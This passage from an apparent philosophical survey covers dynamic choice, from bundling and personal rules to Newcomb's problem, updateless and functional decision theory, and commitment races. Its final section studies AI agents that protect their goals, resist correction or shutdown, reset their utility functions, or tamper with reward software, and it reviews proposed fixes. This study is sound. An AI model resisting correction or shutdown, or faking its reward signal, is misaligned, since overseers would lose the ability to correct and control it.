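With four choices in the bundle, the agent prefers to wait, starting today. The distant choices favour waiting, and under hyperbolic discounting they together count for more than the immediate one. Bundling can't change the preference of an exponential discounter. If it values tomorrow's 100 at 50, it values the rewards in every later pair in the same ratio, 60 to 50, so the total still favours taking the 60s. The agent with a present bias of β = 0.5 and δ = 1 needs only two choices to prefer waiting, because it values two rewards of 60 at 60 + 30 = 90 and two rewards of 100 at 50 + 50 = 100.

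Ainslie and John Monterosso tested bundling on eight rats in 2003. The rats could choose between an immediate drink of sugar solution, whose size the researchers varied, and 150 microlitres of it after three seconds. Each choice produced a single drink in one condition and the same drink three times in a row in the other. The rats chose the larger, later drink more often when each choice covered three drinks.

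In 2001, Kirby and Guastello reported similar experiments in which students faced a choice between a smaller, earlier reward and a larger, later one each week for five weeks. Students who had to choose for all five weeks at once were more likely to take the larger reward than those who chose week by week. The effect was intermediate when the experimenters left students free to choose each week but suggested that their current choice might indicate what they would choose later.

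The rats, and the students who chose for all five weeks, could not change their minds, so their behaviour supports Ainslie's arithmetic but does not show that anyone can enforce a personal rule. The students who received the suggestion are better evidence that people can, because nothing held them to their later choices.

A personal rule lasts only as long as the agent believes that a lapse would set a precedent. Ainslie illustrates this with a story by the economist Richard Thaler, who has just won $300 on football. Someone suggests he invest it to raise his income by $20 a year, but he would rather celebrate. He can spend a rare windfall on a treat without weakening his habit of saving, but spending $300 of his salary might weaken it. The same reasoning gives a tempted agent a motive to see the present occasion as an exception.

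Holton asks whether the belief behind a personal rule is true. People in one experiment kept their hands in cold water longer when they thought doing so indicated a strong heart, although it could not strengthen their hearts. A dieter may likewise be producing a reassuring sign instead of causing her future restraint. But Holton argues that someone who refrains from smoking because she wants to see herself as a person who can refrain really is refraining, not merely producing a sign of some hidden condition like a strong heart.

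Personal rules could also help with the toxin if the billionaire came back every week. To earn the next million, the woman would need to be confident that she will drink next time, and drinking today would preserve that confidence. If he comes only once, she needs a broader rule, such as always doing what she has decided to do, and must believe that one exception would weaken it.

### Has the preference changed after all?

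Ainslie's agent waits because, once it considers the whole series, it prefers to wait. A sceptic may suspect that the same is true of every resolute agent, and that anyone who seems to keep to a plan in spite of their preferences has simply changed them. If preference means whatever a person chooses, the sceptic is right by definition. Andreou instead treats preferences as comparative evaluations, which choices need not reveal, since a person may act out of habit or carry out an earlier plan without weighing her options again.

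We can also imagine a test of whether the diner refused the second glass because of her plan. She faces the same dinner, with the same consequences, but without having decided anything beforehand. If she takes the second glass, her earlier restraint came from the plan. If she still refuses, she may have come to prefer one glass. If she instead learned, after refusing because of her plan, that her evening's work had been postponed, what she did next would tell us little, because her reasons would have changed too.

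Bratman has moved some way towards the sceptic's view. In later work he suggests that when rationality requires someone to keep to a plan, it may also put pressure on her to change her current preferences to fit the plan.

### Permission instead of a plan

Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman question whether resisting temptation requires a plan at all. They discuss Warren Quinn's "self-torturer", a man attached to a device that passes an electric current through his body, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may move up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never permanently return to a lower one. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers to move up. But the highest settings are excruciating, so he would rather stop at 0 than at 1,000. His preferences are therefore circular, although they never change over time.

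Bratman would advise the man to choose a stopping point and keep to it, because otherwise he will regret where he ends up. Tenenbaum and Raffman argue that he has a vague goal, like someone writing a book or finishing a memo. One more second of browsing the web won't prevent anyone from finishing a memo, but several hours will. Rationality therefore permits a person to pass up what would be best at a given moment, and requires her to use this permission often enough to achieve the goal. It doesn't matter whether she stops at a point she had planned.

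The diner can refuse tonight's second glass on these grounds even if she has no policy about wine, because she wants to get enough work done over the months. The woman with the toxin has no comparable goal that drinking it would serve, so the argument gives her no reason to drink it.

This seems to explain correctly why stopping is reasonable, but it helps less in deciding when to stop. The self-torturer is permitted to stop at many settings. If he never stops, we can't point to one step as his mistake. A plan would give him a particular week to refuse the money.

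### Satan's apple

Andreou suggests that if rational agents can be resolute, paying to remove or penalise options may be "needlessly roundabout". These measures might then be useful only to people who are irrationally irresolute. But Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) argue in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* that a perfectly rational agent with unchanging values needs to bind itself in a case they describe.

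Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that he finishes in a finite time. She may take as many as she likes, but God will expel her from the Garden if she takes infinitely many. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, adds that the pieces are worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on to her, and expulsion is worth −10.

| What Eve takes | Total value |
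|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| The first ten pieces | 0.999 |
| Every piece | 1 − 10 = −9 |

Suppose Eve is certain that taking one piece won't affect what she does about the others. If she is going to take finitely many of the others, she can add this one without being expelled. If she is going to take infinitely many, God will expel her anyway, and she may as well have the extra apple. So she should take the first piece, and the same reasoning applies to every later piece. She therefore takes them all and ends up with −9.

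If Eve could irrevocably bind herself, she could take the first million pieces and stop. No number is best, because one more piece is always slightly better, but any large finite number would do. According to Arntzenius and colleagues, merely planning to stop does not help her. When she reaches the next piece she can still take it, and she should, because taking it is still slightly better.

The binding must also be extremely reliable. If Eve had an independent one-in-ten-million chance of taking each later piece, she would almost certainly take infinitely many, so ordinary willpower, which only makes lapses rare, would leave her no better off than having none.

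Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that Eve suffers because she can't bind herself, not because she is irrational. They compare her to an infinite line of advisers in separate cubicles, each responsible for one piece. Each adviser knows he can't influence the others, and each correctly recommends taking his piece. They judge an agent more harshly if it has a useful ability and fails to use it. Suppose Fred must say "0" or "1" infinitely many times and wins a prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects whether he wins, so he is indifferent each time. If he could have made winning more likely by forming an intention at the start, he was irrational not to form it. If he couldn't have done this, he made no mistake.

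Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014) argue in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* that a trader can money-pump agents in situations like Eve's even though nothing is obviously wrong with their preferences. They conclude that if neither binding nor a better way of deliberating can rescue these agents, being exploitable does not prove that an agent's preferences are irrational.

Meacham accepts that the ability to bind oneself is valuable but denies that its absence excuses the standard theory. Giving Eve a way to bind herself adds options and so creates a different decision problem, and her success there doesn't make the theory's advice any better in the original one. He would excuse the theory if every rule led Eve to disaster, but some rules do not. One of them, which he calls "cohesive decision theory", recommends whatever the agent would originally have wanted to bind itself to do. Under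 this rule, Eve may stop after a million pieces even though nothing forces her to.

An agent that physically can't stop eating has a limitation, like an agent with no rope to bind itself, but neither limitation is a failure of reasoning. Eve, however, can refuse the next piece. She takes it because her decision theory requires it, and more willpower would only help her follow that theory more faithfully. To refuse, she would have to choose by a different rule.

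## Would an agent replace its own decision theory?

Before Satan offers her the first piece, Eve can foresee that her decision theory will lead her to eat the whole apple. By that same theory, she should replace it if she can. Most work on replacing a decision theory uses a simpler problem, in which an agent makes a single choice and someone predicts it.

### Newcomb's problem

An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only box B. Before the agent arrived, a predictor studied it and put the million in box B if and only if she expected it to take only that box. Robert Nozick published the problem in 1969. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) assume that the predictor has been right 99 per cent of the time and that dollars stand for utility.

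Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news. It weighs each outcome by its probability given that the agent takes that action:

Taking one box = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = $990,000

Taking both boxes = 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = $11,000

Causal decision theory counts only what the action brings about. The agent can no longer affect what is in box B, so it holds fixed the probability p that the box is full:

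Taking one box = p × 1,000,000

Taking both boxes = p × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Taking both is better by $1,000 whatever p is, so a causal decision theorist takes both.

The two camps agree that agents disposed to take one box will average $990,000 and agents disposed to take both will average $11,000. Causal decision theorists usually reply that the predictor rewards irrationality. They can also point to cases where evidential reasoning looks foolish. In one, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. An evidential decision theorist may give up smoking because learning that she smokes would be bad news, although giving up would not prevent the cancer.

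Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish Newcomb's problem from the smoking lesion problem by offering a causal decision theorist a precommitment in each. She would commit to taking one box, because her commitment affects what the predictor puts in it, but she would refuse to commit to not smoking, because that has no effect on whether she has the lesion.

### Why a causal decision theorist would rewrite itself

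A program that can edit its own code can make the first of these commitments by itself. Suppose it follows causal decision theory and learns on Monday that a predictor will read its code on Tuesday and present the boxes on Wednesday.

If the program leaves its code alone, it will take both boxes on Wednesday, because by then nothing it does will affect box B. The predictor will probably foresee this when she reads the code on Tuesday and leave box B empty, so the program expects $11,000. If it first rewrites itself to take only box B, she will probably fill the box, so it expects $990,000. The rewrite happens before she reads the code and changes what she does, so the whole difference counts in its favour under causal decision theory. The program would pay up to $979,000 to make the change.

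By Tuesday night the program would refuse the same rewrite even for free, because box B is already full or empty and taking only box B yields $1,000 less either way. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, point out that the program's preferences are the same on both days. Its choices are dynamically inconsistent because the set of facts it treats as beyond its influence has changed, not because it is impatient.

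They give a similar example in which someone will copy a program and make it play a prisoner's dilemma against its copy. Each program gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. Before it is copied, the program would rewrite itself to cooperate. Afterwards, each program treats the other's behaviour as independent of its own and refuses the rewrite, even though identical programs in identical situations will do the same thing.

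A rewrite also helps only if it changes something the predictor examines. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) makes this the main question in comparing decision theories. A predictor who goes by age, sex and education will make the same prediction whichever theory the agent adopts, whereas one who measures the agent's body language or brain activity may not. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) imagines a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. An English causal decision theorist would gain nothing by changing theories, because the prediction would stay the same.

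### Son-of-CDT

The program would not rewrite itself to take a single box in every case. Suppose a second predictor copied its code on Sunday and will use the copy to fill another pair of boxes. On Monday, the program cannot change that copy. The predictor may be able to predict the rewrite from the old code, but the program treats her prediction as fixed too. It therefore writes new code that takes both of her boxes.

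Researchers call the result son-of-CDT, where CDT stands for causal decision theory. Arbital's *Son of CDT*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, explains that such an agent takes one box only if the predictor's knowledge of it results from its creation. Any agents it builds will treat that same moment as special. An updateless agent, described below, does not.

| When the predictor read the code | Unmodified program | Son-of-CDT | Updateless agent |
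|---|---|---|---|
| Before Monday's rewrite | Both boxes, $11,000 | Both boxes, $11,000 | One box, $990,000 |
| After Monday's rewrite | Both boxes, $11,000 | One box, $990,000 | One box, $990,000 |

Meacham considers a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor makes the prediction before the agent is born. A causal decision theorist who could bind herself from the day she was born would still take both boxes and would probably get only $1,000.

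Soares and Fallenstein use a blackmail case to show how much this could matter. A researcher has a program's original code and can release a virus that would cost each of them $150 million. He demands $100 million from the program, and will release the virus only if he is confident that it will pay. A program certain to refuse would therefore be safe. Before he decides, the program can install a patch that makes it refuse. But he will predict its behaviour from the original code, so a program that reasons causally concludes that the patch can't deter him. If it is sure that he will expect payment, it expects the patch to increase its loss from $100 million to $150 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it might pay $49 million to avoid the patch.

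### Acting as one would have committed to act

An agent could avoid these losses by always doing what it would have committed itself to do, even if it never had the chance to commit. Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory along these lines in 2009. The agent compares whole policies using the beliefs it had before it observed anything, picks the best, and does what that policy prescribes for its current situation.

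An updateless agent still uses what it learns to determine which part of its policy applies, but not to change its ranking of policies. MacAskill objected that an agent that initially believed it preferred avocado sandwiches would have to keep choosing them after finding that it liked hummus better. Abram Demski, a researcher who defends the theory, replied that the best policy according to the agent's initial beliefs is to choose whichever filling it turns out to like.

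Functional decision theory adds an account of what a choice can influence. Yudkowsky and Soares treat a decision as the output of a mathematical function, and recommend the output that would lead to the best outcome. Two working calculators will both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though neither affects the other. Similarly, a predictor with an accurate model of the agent is in effect doing the agent's calculation. When the agent in Newcomb's problem considers taking one box, it therefore supposes that the predictor reached the same answer and filled that box. In the smoking lesion problem, the lesion doesn't calculate anything, so the agent concludes that its choice has no influence on whether it has the lesion, and it smokes.

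*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) treats updatelessness and this wider notion of influence as separate parts of the theory, so an agent can have one without the other. Soares and Fallenstein note that an updateless causal decision theorist would refuse to pay an ordinary blackmailer but would still pay one who had taken its original code.

Updatelessness matters most when the agent can see what the predictor did. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills box B if she expects the agent to leave box A behind on seeing both boxes full. Now an evidential decision theorist also takes both, because it can already see the million and taking only one box would no longer be evidence that the money is there. The 2023 paper calculates that the agent can expect about $11,000 without a precommitment and $990,010 with one, including $10 from the 1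 per cent of cases in which it finds box B empty and takes the $1,000. An evidential decision theorist therefore also has reason to rewrite itself before the prediction, and according to Yudkowsky and Soares it would even pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing the boxes.

Functional decision theory has a central unsolved problem. If the agent's function returns "one box", it does so by mathematical necessity. Asking what would happen if it returned "both" is therefore like asking what would happen if 6288 + 1048 were 7337. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has a satisfactory way to answer such questions. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, warns that in ordinary mathematics everything follows from a false statement of this kind, including that box B contains a round square. MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about which function a physical system computes. A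 foreign calculator that puts a minus sign before every positive answer might be doing different sums, or the same sums in a different notation.

### What updatelessness costs

In a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging, a predictor named Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over $100 on tails. The coin lands tails. Omega then explains all this and asks the agent for $100.

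Value of the policy of paying = 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950

Before the toss, any agent that cares only about money would commit to paying. After the toss, causal and evidential decision theorists refuse, because paying can now only make them poorer. An updateless agent hands over the $100 for the sake of a reward it knows it will not get, even if it first hears of the game after the toss.

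The agent can lose more than $100. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) considers a version in which Omega keeps asking for payment on the same coin toss. If each request comes with the same promise about heads, each further payment also looks worth $4,950 by the agent's initial beliefs. After fifty requests, the agent has lost $5,000 and still has the same reason to pay.

The agent also relies heavily on those initial beliefs being reasonable. With these stakes, it will pay whenever its initial probability of heads was above 1 in 101, even if it has since learned that the coin had tails on both sides.

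MacAskill's Bomb is a more extreme case. An agent must take one of two boxes. The right-hand box costs $100, and the left-hand box contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death. A long-dead predictor put the bomb there because she predicted that the agent would take the right-hand box. She would not have put it there if she had predicted the left-hand box. She is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. The agent can see the bomb and knows that nobody will ever predict its actions again.

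Functional decision theory recommends the left-hand box. An agent with a policy of taking it saves $100 and has a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of burning to death. The policy has the higher expected value unless burning to death is worse than losing $10²⁶. MacAskill thinks no theory should recommend the worse outcome to an agent that knows exactly what each option will bring.

Demski answers that we should judge a policy by how likely it is to put agents in the situation. By that standard, the agent facing the bomb has an excellent policy and has had extraordinarily bad luck. That is a good reason to adopt the policy beforehand, but a weaker reason for someone who is looking at the bomb and can still pay $100 to live.

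### Does self-replacement show that a theory is wrong?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the correct decision theory should recommend its own use. They conclude that causal decision theory is not correct, because it recommends that agents stop using it as soon as they can for cases where their choices will be predicted later. They report that the causal decision theorists Simon Burgess and James Joyce accept this recommendation but still defend the theory.

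Without some restriction, the argument would count against every theory. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) imagines a government that tortures everyone who believes functional decision theory, which would give the theory's followers an excellent reason to stop believing it. One defender replied that anybody can invent such a world for any theory, and that these problems are unfair. Yudkowsky and Soares regard a problem as unfair if it directly rewards or punishes a way of deciding. Newcomb's problem is fair by this standard, because any agent that predictably takes one box gets the million, however it reached its decision. MacAskill objects that they haven't precisely defined which problems are fair.

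Meacham proposes a more careful test, which a decision theory passes if it ranks the behaviour of its own followers among the best available. He excludes agents that expect to forget things, want different things later, or make mistakes. Someone who knows she will come to care only about money, for example, has reason to distrust her later choices under any decision theory. Even with these exclusions, evidential decision theory fails the test in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, and causal decision theory fails it in the Satan's apple problem.

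Both theories would pass if their followers could always bind themselves, but Meacham rejects this excuse here, as he did in Eve's case. He compares it with a defence of causal decision theory in another case. Death has predicted whether a man will go to Damascus or Aleppo and is waiting for him there. As soon as the man leans towards one city, causal reasoning favours the other. If he is walking between them, he may turn back and forth for hours. He would do better by tossing a coin whose result Death couldn't predict, but Meacham doesn't think this excuses the theory either.

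Meacham counts failing the test against a theory, but allows that other considerations might outweigh the failure. His own rule, which requires agents to do whatever they would originally have bound themselves to do, also has faults. An alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of her local bar would have bound herself to go there and not drink, so the rule requires her to go, even though she expects to drink.

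Passing such a test doesn't show that a theory is right either. Arbital's *Reflective stability* calls an agent reflectively stable in some respect if it would only build successors that think as it does in that respect. An agent that accepts any option with a good enough expected result may not meet this definition, because it might approve of building an agent that looks for the best option as well as one like itself. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, observes that son-of-CDT and updateless decision theory both seem to be stable. Each would keep its own rule after inspecting it, just as agents with different goals might each keep their own. But they act differently towards the predictor who copied the code on Sunday, so we can't use stability to determine which is right.

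This means that a bad decision theory may not correct itself as the agent becomes more capable. An unstable one can undermine a designer's proof that the agent is safe. *Why Reflective Stability is Important* gives the example of a program whose designer has proved it safe assuming that a search inside it runs exactly 100 times. If the program rewrites itself to search longer, the proof no longer applies.

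### Judging acts and dispositions separately

MacAskill thinks the argument from self-replacement conflates the question of which act is right with the question of which disposition is right to have. We can use causal decision theory to evaluate acts, dispositions, rules and whole characters. In Newcomb's problem, it may then be right to be someone who takes one box, even though taking both is the right act. This is close to Parfit's view of the man who drank the drug, though MacAskill prefers to say that a rational disposition sometimes produces an irrational act.

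Schwarz adds that an agent can often get the benefits of a new decision theory by changing its utility function instead, as MacIntosh proposed for N's leaders. A man too proud to pay blackmailers can deter them without changing his decision theory. Schwarz admits that such a man would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but thinks nothing like that problem comes up in practice. He also describes a case where functional decision theory makes its followers worse off. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, and believes his father faced the same choice and followed the theory. If the theory recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, so it tells him to have them.

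MacAskill and his opponents would both advise the program on Monday to rewrite itself before the predictor reads its code. They disagree about what it should do if it missed its chance, or if the predictor had already read the code on Sunday. The two sides would therefore design different agents, so their dispute is about more than the word "rational".

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026), a post on the forum where much of this work appeared, tries to settle the dispute by dividing the subject in two. Decision theory would cover which choices are rational, and "commitment theory" would cover how an agent should force its future self to be irrational. The post proposes that readers make a "great commitment" to do whatever it would have been good to commit to beforehand. For example, a driver might find someone dying in the desert but rescue only people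 she predicts will pay her $1,000 in town. A person who has made the great commitment pays, and can still regard paying as irrational.

Wei Dai objected that this was giving up too early. He would first want to rule out a better account of rationality under which agents could always do what is rational. The post's author doesn't think the new framing is ultimately correct, and recommends it mainly because it makes the advice easier to accept.

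The great commitment also doesn't specify a date. Son-of-CDT does what it would have been good to commit to on Monday, while an updateless agent has no such starting point. According to the post, this difference hardly matters for people, because nobody has predicted them in enough detail from before they made the commitment. That seems right for people, but a program's developers may well have kept its earlier code, which could be used to predict it.

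### Commitment races

One reader of the post asked whether he had just committed himself to insisting on $9 whenever he and someone else had $10 to divide. This would be a good commitment if everyone he met gave way, but someone else who had read the post might also insist on $9, and then the two could not agree on a split.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, describes what happens when agents that care only about consequences can make commitments and learn about each other's. Such agents threaten anyone who they expect will give in, and they give in to threats that they believe. Each therefore wants to commit itself before the other does. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and the first to throw out her steering wheel wins. We can give the game these payoffs for one driver:

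| | The other swerves | The other drives on |
|---|---|---|
| She swerves | 3 | 1 |
| She drives on | 4 | 0 |

Suppose each driver can either immediately commit to driving on or think first. If both think first, they agree to swerve. If only one thinks first, she discovers that the other has committed and swerves alone. Let q be the chance that the other driver commits immediately.

Value of committing at once = 4 × (1 − q)

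Value of thinking first = 3 × (1 − q) + 1 × q = 3 − 2q

Committing at once is better whenever q is less than a half. If drivers copy whichever choice is doing better, half of them will end up committing at once. A quarter of all meetings then end in a crash, and drivers get an average payoff of 2 instead of the 3 they would get if everyone thought first.

In Kokotajlo's account, which agent goes first depends on how much each has learned about the other when it commits, and not necessarily on which acts earlier. An agent that becomes updateless makes many commitments at once, so it may want to do this before it has thought much about whom it will meet. He imagines two artificial agents that each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them. They use different formulas for a fair division, so each regards the other's reasonable demand as bullying, and they end up at war.

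Kokotajlo considers the objection that capable agents would foresee this problem. He replies that they are under pressure to commit early, while they still know too little to foresee it. He also accepts that threats and ruinous fights are fairly rare among people, but says that a program could make an unbreakable commitment by altering its code. When he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on. He is now glad that he had no way to bind himself to that resolution.

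### Leaving room for later insight

An agent could commit now but reserve the right to reconsider if it discovers it overlooked something. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, develop this idea for agents that have not conceived of some possibilities. When such an agent becomes aware of a new possibility, it works out what its initial beliefs should have been had it known of that possibility. It then follows the policy that is best by those revised beliefs.

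The agent that Omega has asked for $100 doesn't change its policy when it sees tails. But suppose it realises that, if the coin had landed heads, it could have met either Omega or a rival who gives $20,000 to people who would have refused to pay Omega, each with a probability of 0.25.

Paying = 0.25 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $2,450

Refusing = 0.25 × 20,000 = $5,000

The open-minded agent now refuses. One reader objected that any way of revoking a commitment gives up value. Replying to comments on *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé and colleagues argue that the agent gives up no expected value, because it does what would have been best by the beliefs it now thinks it should have started with.

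This seems a good answer when the agent has overlooked something about a coin. It is less helpful in a commitment race, where the agent may have to decide in advance which discoveries can change its mind. If it would reconsider after learning that an opponent has committed, the opponent gains by committing first. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) argues that no rule can settle which discoveries should count independently of what the agent already believes. Updateless agents with different initial beliefs may therefore choose conflicting policies.

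Two recent papers look for joint commitments that parties can accept without first agreeing on how each will behave. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026) studies agreements to replace a game with one that has the same structure but gives everyone a higher payoff in every outcome. In Chicken, the drivers might agree to move to a track where each outcome is worth 0.5 more to both of them. The differences between payoffs stay the same, so the drivers have the same reasons as before to swerve or drive on, and both gain whatever they do.

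Padding the cars to raise the crash payoff by 0.5, with the other payoffs unchanged, would be a mistake. Driving on would become less risky, so two thirds of the drivers would commit at once, and the average payoff would fall from 2 to about 1.67.

*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) deals with the problem of trust by using commitments that an outsider can check by watching the game. In its example, two countries with rival claims to territory at sea may invade each other, so they agree to settle the claims through a substitute game. Neither country needs to predict what the other will do before it signs, but they must agree before either commits on its own to taking the territory by force.

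## Would an agent keep the goals it has?

A program that rewrites itself to take one box in Newcomb's problem changes how it chooses but keeps its goal of making money, and it judges the change by that goal. An agent considering a change to the goal itself also has to judge the new goal by the old one, which usually gives it a reason to refuse.

### Keeping a goal as a means to it

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost all goal-directed systems will protect their utility functions from modification. Suppose a robot wants only to play chess. If its later self also wants to play checkers, it will play less chess, so the change is a loss by the robot's present goal. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013) restates the argument and concludes that the robot would resist anyone who tried to change its goal in this way.

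The argument assumes only that the robot keeps its goal because doing so leads to more chess, not that it is attached to the goal or dislikes change. It will therefore give the goal up if that leads to even more chess. Self-Aware Systems' examples of giving up a goal include a very poor system that accepts payment to promote a marketer's products. The father in Parfit's example had a similar strategic reason when he drank the drug to protect his children.

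The argument also applies to the agent's goals as a whole, not to each one separately. A robot that loves chess and slightly enjoys checkers might give up its interest in checkers in exchange for a supply of chess partners. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes the same point about self-preservation, which may help with one of an agent's goals without helping with the whole set.

*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* makes the stronger claim that an agent will never choose an action that alters its utility function, provided the agent cares only about maximising that function and is intelligent enough to predict the alteration. If an agent doesn't meet both conditions, what it does depends on which one it fails.

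### Three ways to value the future

Everitt and colleagues modeled the argument mathematically. At every step, the agent acts on the world and also selects the policy that will choose its next action. In a second version, it selects its next utility function instead, and its later self follows the policy that is best according to that function. If the agent selects the policy or utility function it already has, it leaves itself unmodified.

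Let h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on be the histories up to the end of each step. The agent's utility function is u₁ now, u₂ at the next step, and so on, and each gives a score between 0 and 1. The discount factor γ is less than 1. Everitt and colleagues compare three ways of valuing a course of action:

Hedonistic value = E_now[u₂(h₁) + γ × u₃(h₂) + γ² × u₄(h₃) + …]

Ignorant value = E_now[u₁(h₁) + γ × u₁(h₂) + γ² × u₁(h₃) + …]

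Realistic value = E_real[u₁(h₁) + γ × u₁(h₂) + γ² × u₁(h₃) + …]

E_now is the average the agent would expect if it followed its present policy for every later action. E_real is the average it expects given the policies it will actually have when it takes those actions. A hedonistic agent scores each step by the utility function it will have adopted by the end of that step. An ignorant agent uses its present utility function throughout but overlooks how a modification will change its behaviour. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function but predicts its later behaviour correctly.

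We can apply the formulas to the chess program that finds a command that resets its utility function to a constant 1. Suppose each step is one game, a win scores 1 and anything else 0, the program wins 60 per cent of its games, and γ is 0.9. If it leaves the function alone, all three formulas give 0.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 6. If it resets the function during the first game, its later self will have no reason to prefer good moves and will win, say, 5 per cent of the time.

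| Type of agent | Value of keeping the function | Value of resetting it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.05 / (1 − 0.9) = 1.05 |

The hedonistic program resets the function. Everitt and colleagues proved that this is every hedonistic agent's best policy, because no future can be worth more than 1 / (1 − γ) and the reset guarantees that amount. Afterwards the program may act only to keep itself running and collect perfect scores, which could make it hard to stop, or it may do nothing to prevent someone from switching it off.

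The ignorant program is indifferent to self-modification. Everitt and colleagues proved that two policies have the same ignorant value if they take the same actions in the world and differ only in how they modify the agent. An ignorant Mars rover might therefore take a short cut that will wreck its computer, because it expects to keep steering as well as it does now. Such an agent need not lack intelligence, since it could understand that it can modify itself and still choose by the ignorant formula.

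Only the realistic program refuses the reset. The general theorem is that if a realistic agent starts with the best policy by u₁, every policy it later adopts will also choose the best actions by u₁. To prove this, suppose the agent considers handing over to a policy that would act worse, by u₁, after some observation. The agent gives every possible observation a nonzero probability, so the handover would lower the expected value of its current action. An agent that takes the best available action will therefore not make the handover. Its next policy must be as good by u₁ as the present one, and the same reasoning applies to each policy after that.

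Bill Hibbard proved in 2012 that at least one of an agent's best policies never modifies the agent. That result is less reassuring than the later theorem because it also holds for ignorant agents, and an ignorant agent may wreck itself if it rates doing so as highly as staying the same. The later theorem covers all of a realistic agent's best policies. Such an agent may still rewrite itself, for instance to run faster, but never in a way that makes its actions worse by its original standard.

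Everitt and colleagues admit that realistic agents do well by u₁ almost by definition, since that is what the realistic formula measures. The comparison is still useful because it shows that Omohundro's argument depends on how an agent evaluates the future. A more intelligent hedonistic program would still not keep its goal and would only find the command sooner.

### Where the guarantee stops

The theorem covers only situations that the agent's own choices can lead to. For the chess program, these include every reply the opponent might make, but not positions that follow a move the program wouldn't choose. Suppose it always opens by advancing its king's pawn. It could replace itself with a version that plays just as well after that opening but resigns after any other. The replacement loses nothing by u₁, because the other openings never occur when the program chooses its own moves. But if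 an operator makes the first move by hand, or a fault sends the wrong one, the new version resigns.

An agent that keeps its utility function may still tamper with the evidence that the function uses. A realistic chess program that values reward won't reset its utility function, but it may alter the chessboard software to report a win after every game. It would then receive full reward by its original utility function without playing the chess its designer wanted.

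Finally, the model assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do. An agent that only estimates the effects can lose its goals through a series of small mistakes, as a later section explains.

### Resisting correction

A realistic agent protects u₁ whether or not its designer intended it. Suppose the designer of the chess program meant to reward wins but mistakenly rewarded captured pieces. When she tries to correct the function, the program uses the mistaken one to evaluate the change. It predicts that its corrected self will capture fewer pieces, so it prefers to stay as it is.

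Everitt and colleagues add that a realistic agent may get rid of useful habits. To avoid settling too early on a false picture of the world, an agent sometimes has to try actions that look inferior. Each trial lowers its expected utility, so it may rewrite itself to stop exploring. Similarly, if designers plan to overwrite the agent's utility function as it learns what they want, the agent will have an incentive to rewrite itself so that it doesn't learn.

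A designer could get around this by writing a single permanent utility function that scores outcomes by whatever goal the evidence supports. New evidence then changes what the agent does without changing the function, just as learning from experience can be part of following a policy. A realistic agent would protect this function, and with it the agent's readiness to learn. But the designer has to specify correctly what counts as evidence, and a mistake in that specification is as hard to repair as the mistake about captured pieces.

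Another method is to compensate the agent for being corrected. If the chess program expects 8 from captures when left alone and 3 after the correction, a bonus of 5 makes it indifferent between the two. It then has no reason to resist correction or to help with it, so it won't repair a broken correction button and may build a successor without one.

A more recent proposal is to train agents that have preferences only between futures of the same length. Such an agent would prefer a good hour of chess to a bad one, but have no preference between running for one hour and for two. Under some further conditions, it chooses as if the probabilities of being switched off at different times did not matter. It therefore has no reason to give anything up to prevent a shutdown, and once it is off, its designer can install a different goal. The proposal works less well when the designer wants to edit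 the agent while it is running. Such an edit doesn't affect how long the agent runs, so the agent may still prefer to keep its old goal.

### Desires drawn at random

Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent's utility function does not depend on modifications themselves, but a real agent might like or dislike being changed. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow drops this assumption and asks what we could expect from a rational agent, whom he calls Sia, if we knew nothing about her desires.

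Gallow represents an agent's desires by a function that assigns each possible outcome a number for how much she likes it. He treats this function as drawn at random and makes three assumptions: the expected number is the same for every outcome, the actual number is as likely to be above that average as below it by the same amount, and the number for one outcome gives no information about the number for any other. He proves that, in a single decision, she is then just as likely to prefer one act to another as the reverse.

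The symmetry disappears when Sia can change her desires before she acts. Suppose she will later choose between prizes a and b. If she keeps her desires, she will choose whichever prize she now prefers, but if she changes them, she will choose a.

Suppose first that she cares only about the prize. Half of her possible desires favour a, in which case it makes no difference whether she changes them. The other half favour b, in which case she should keep them. So none of her possible desires gives her a reason to change.

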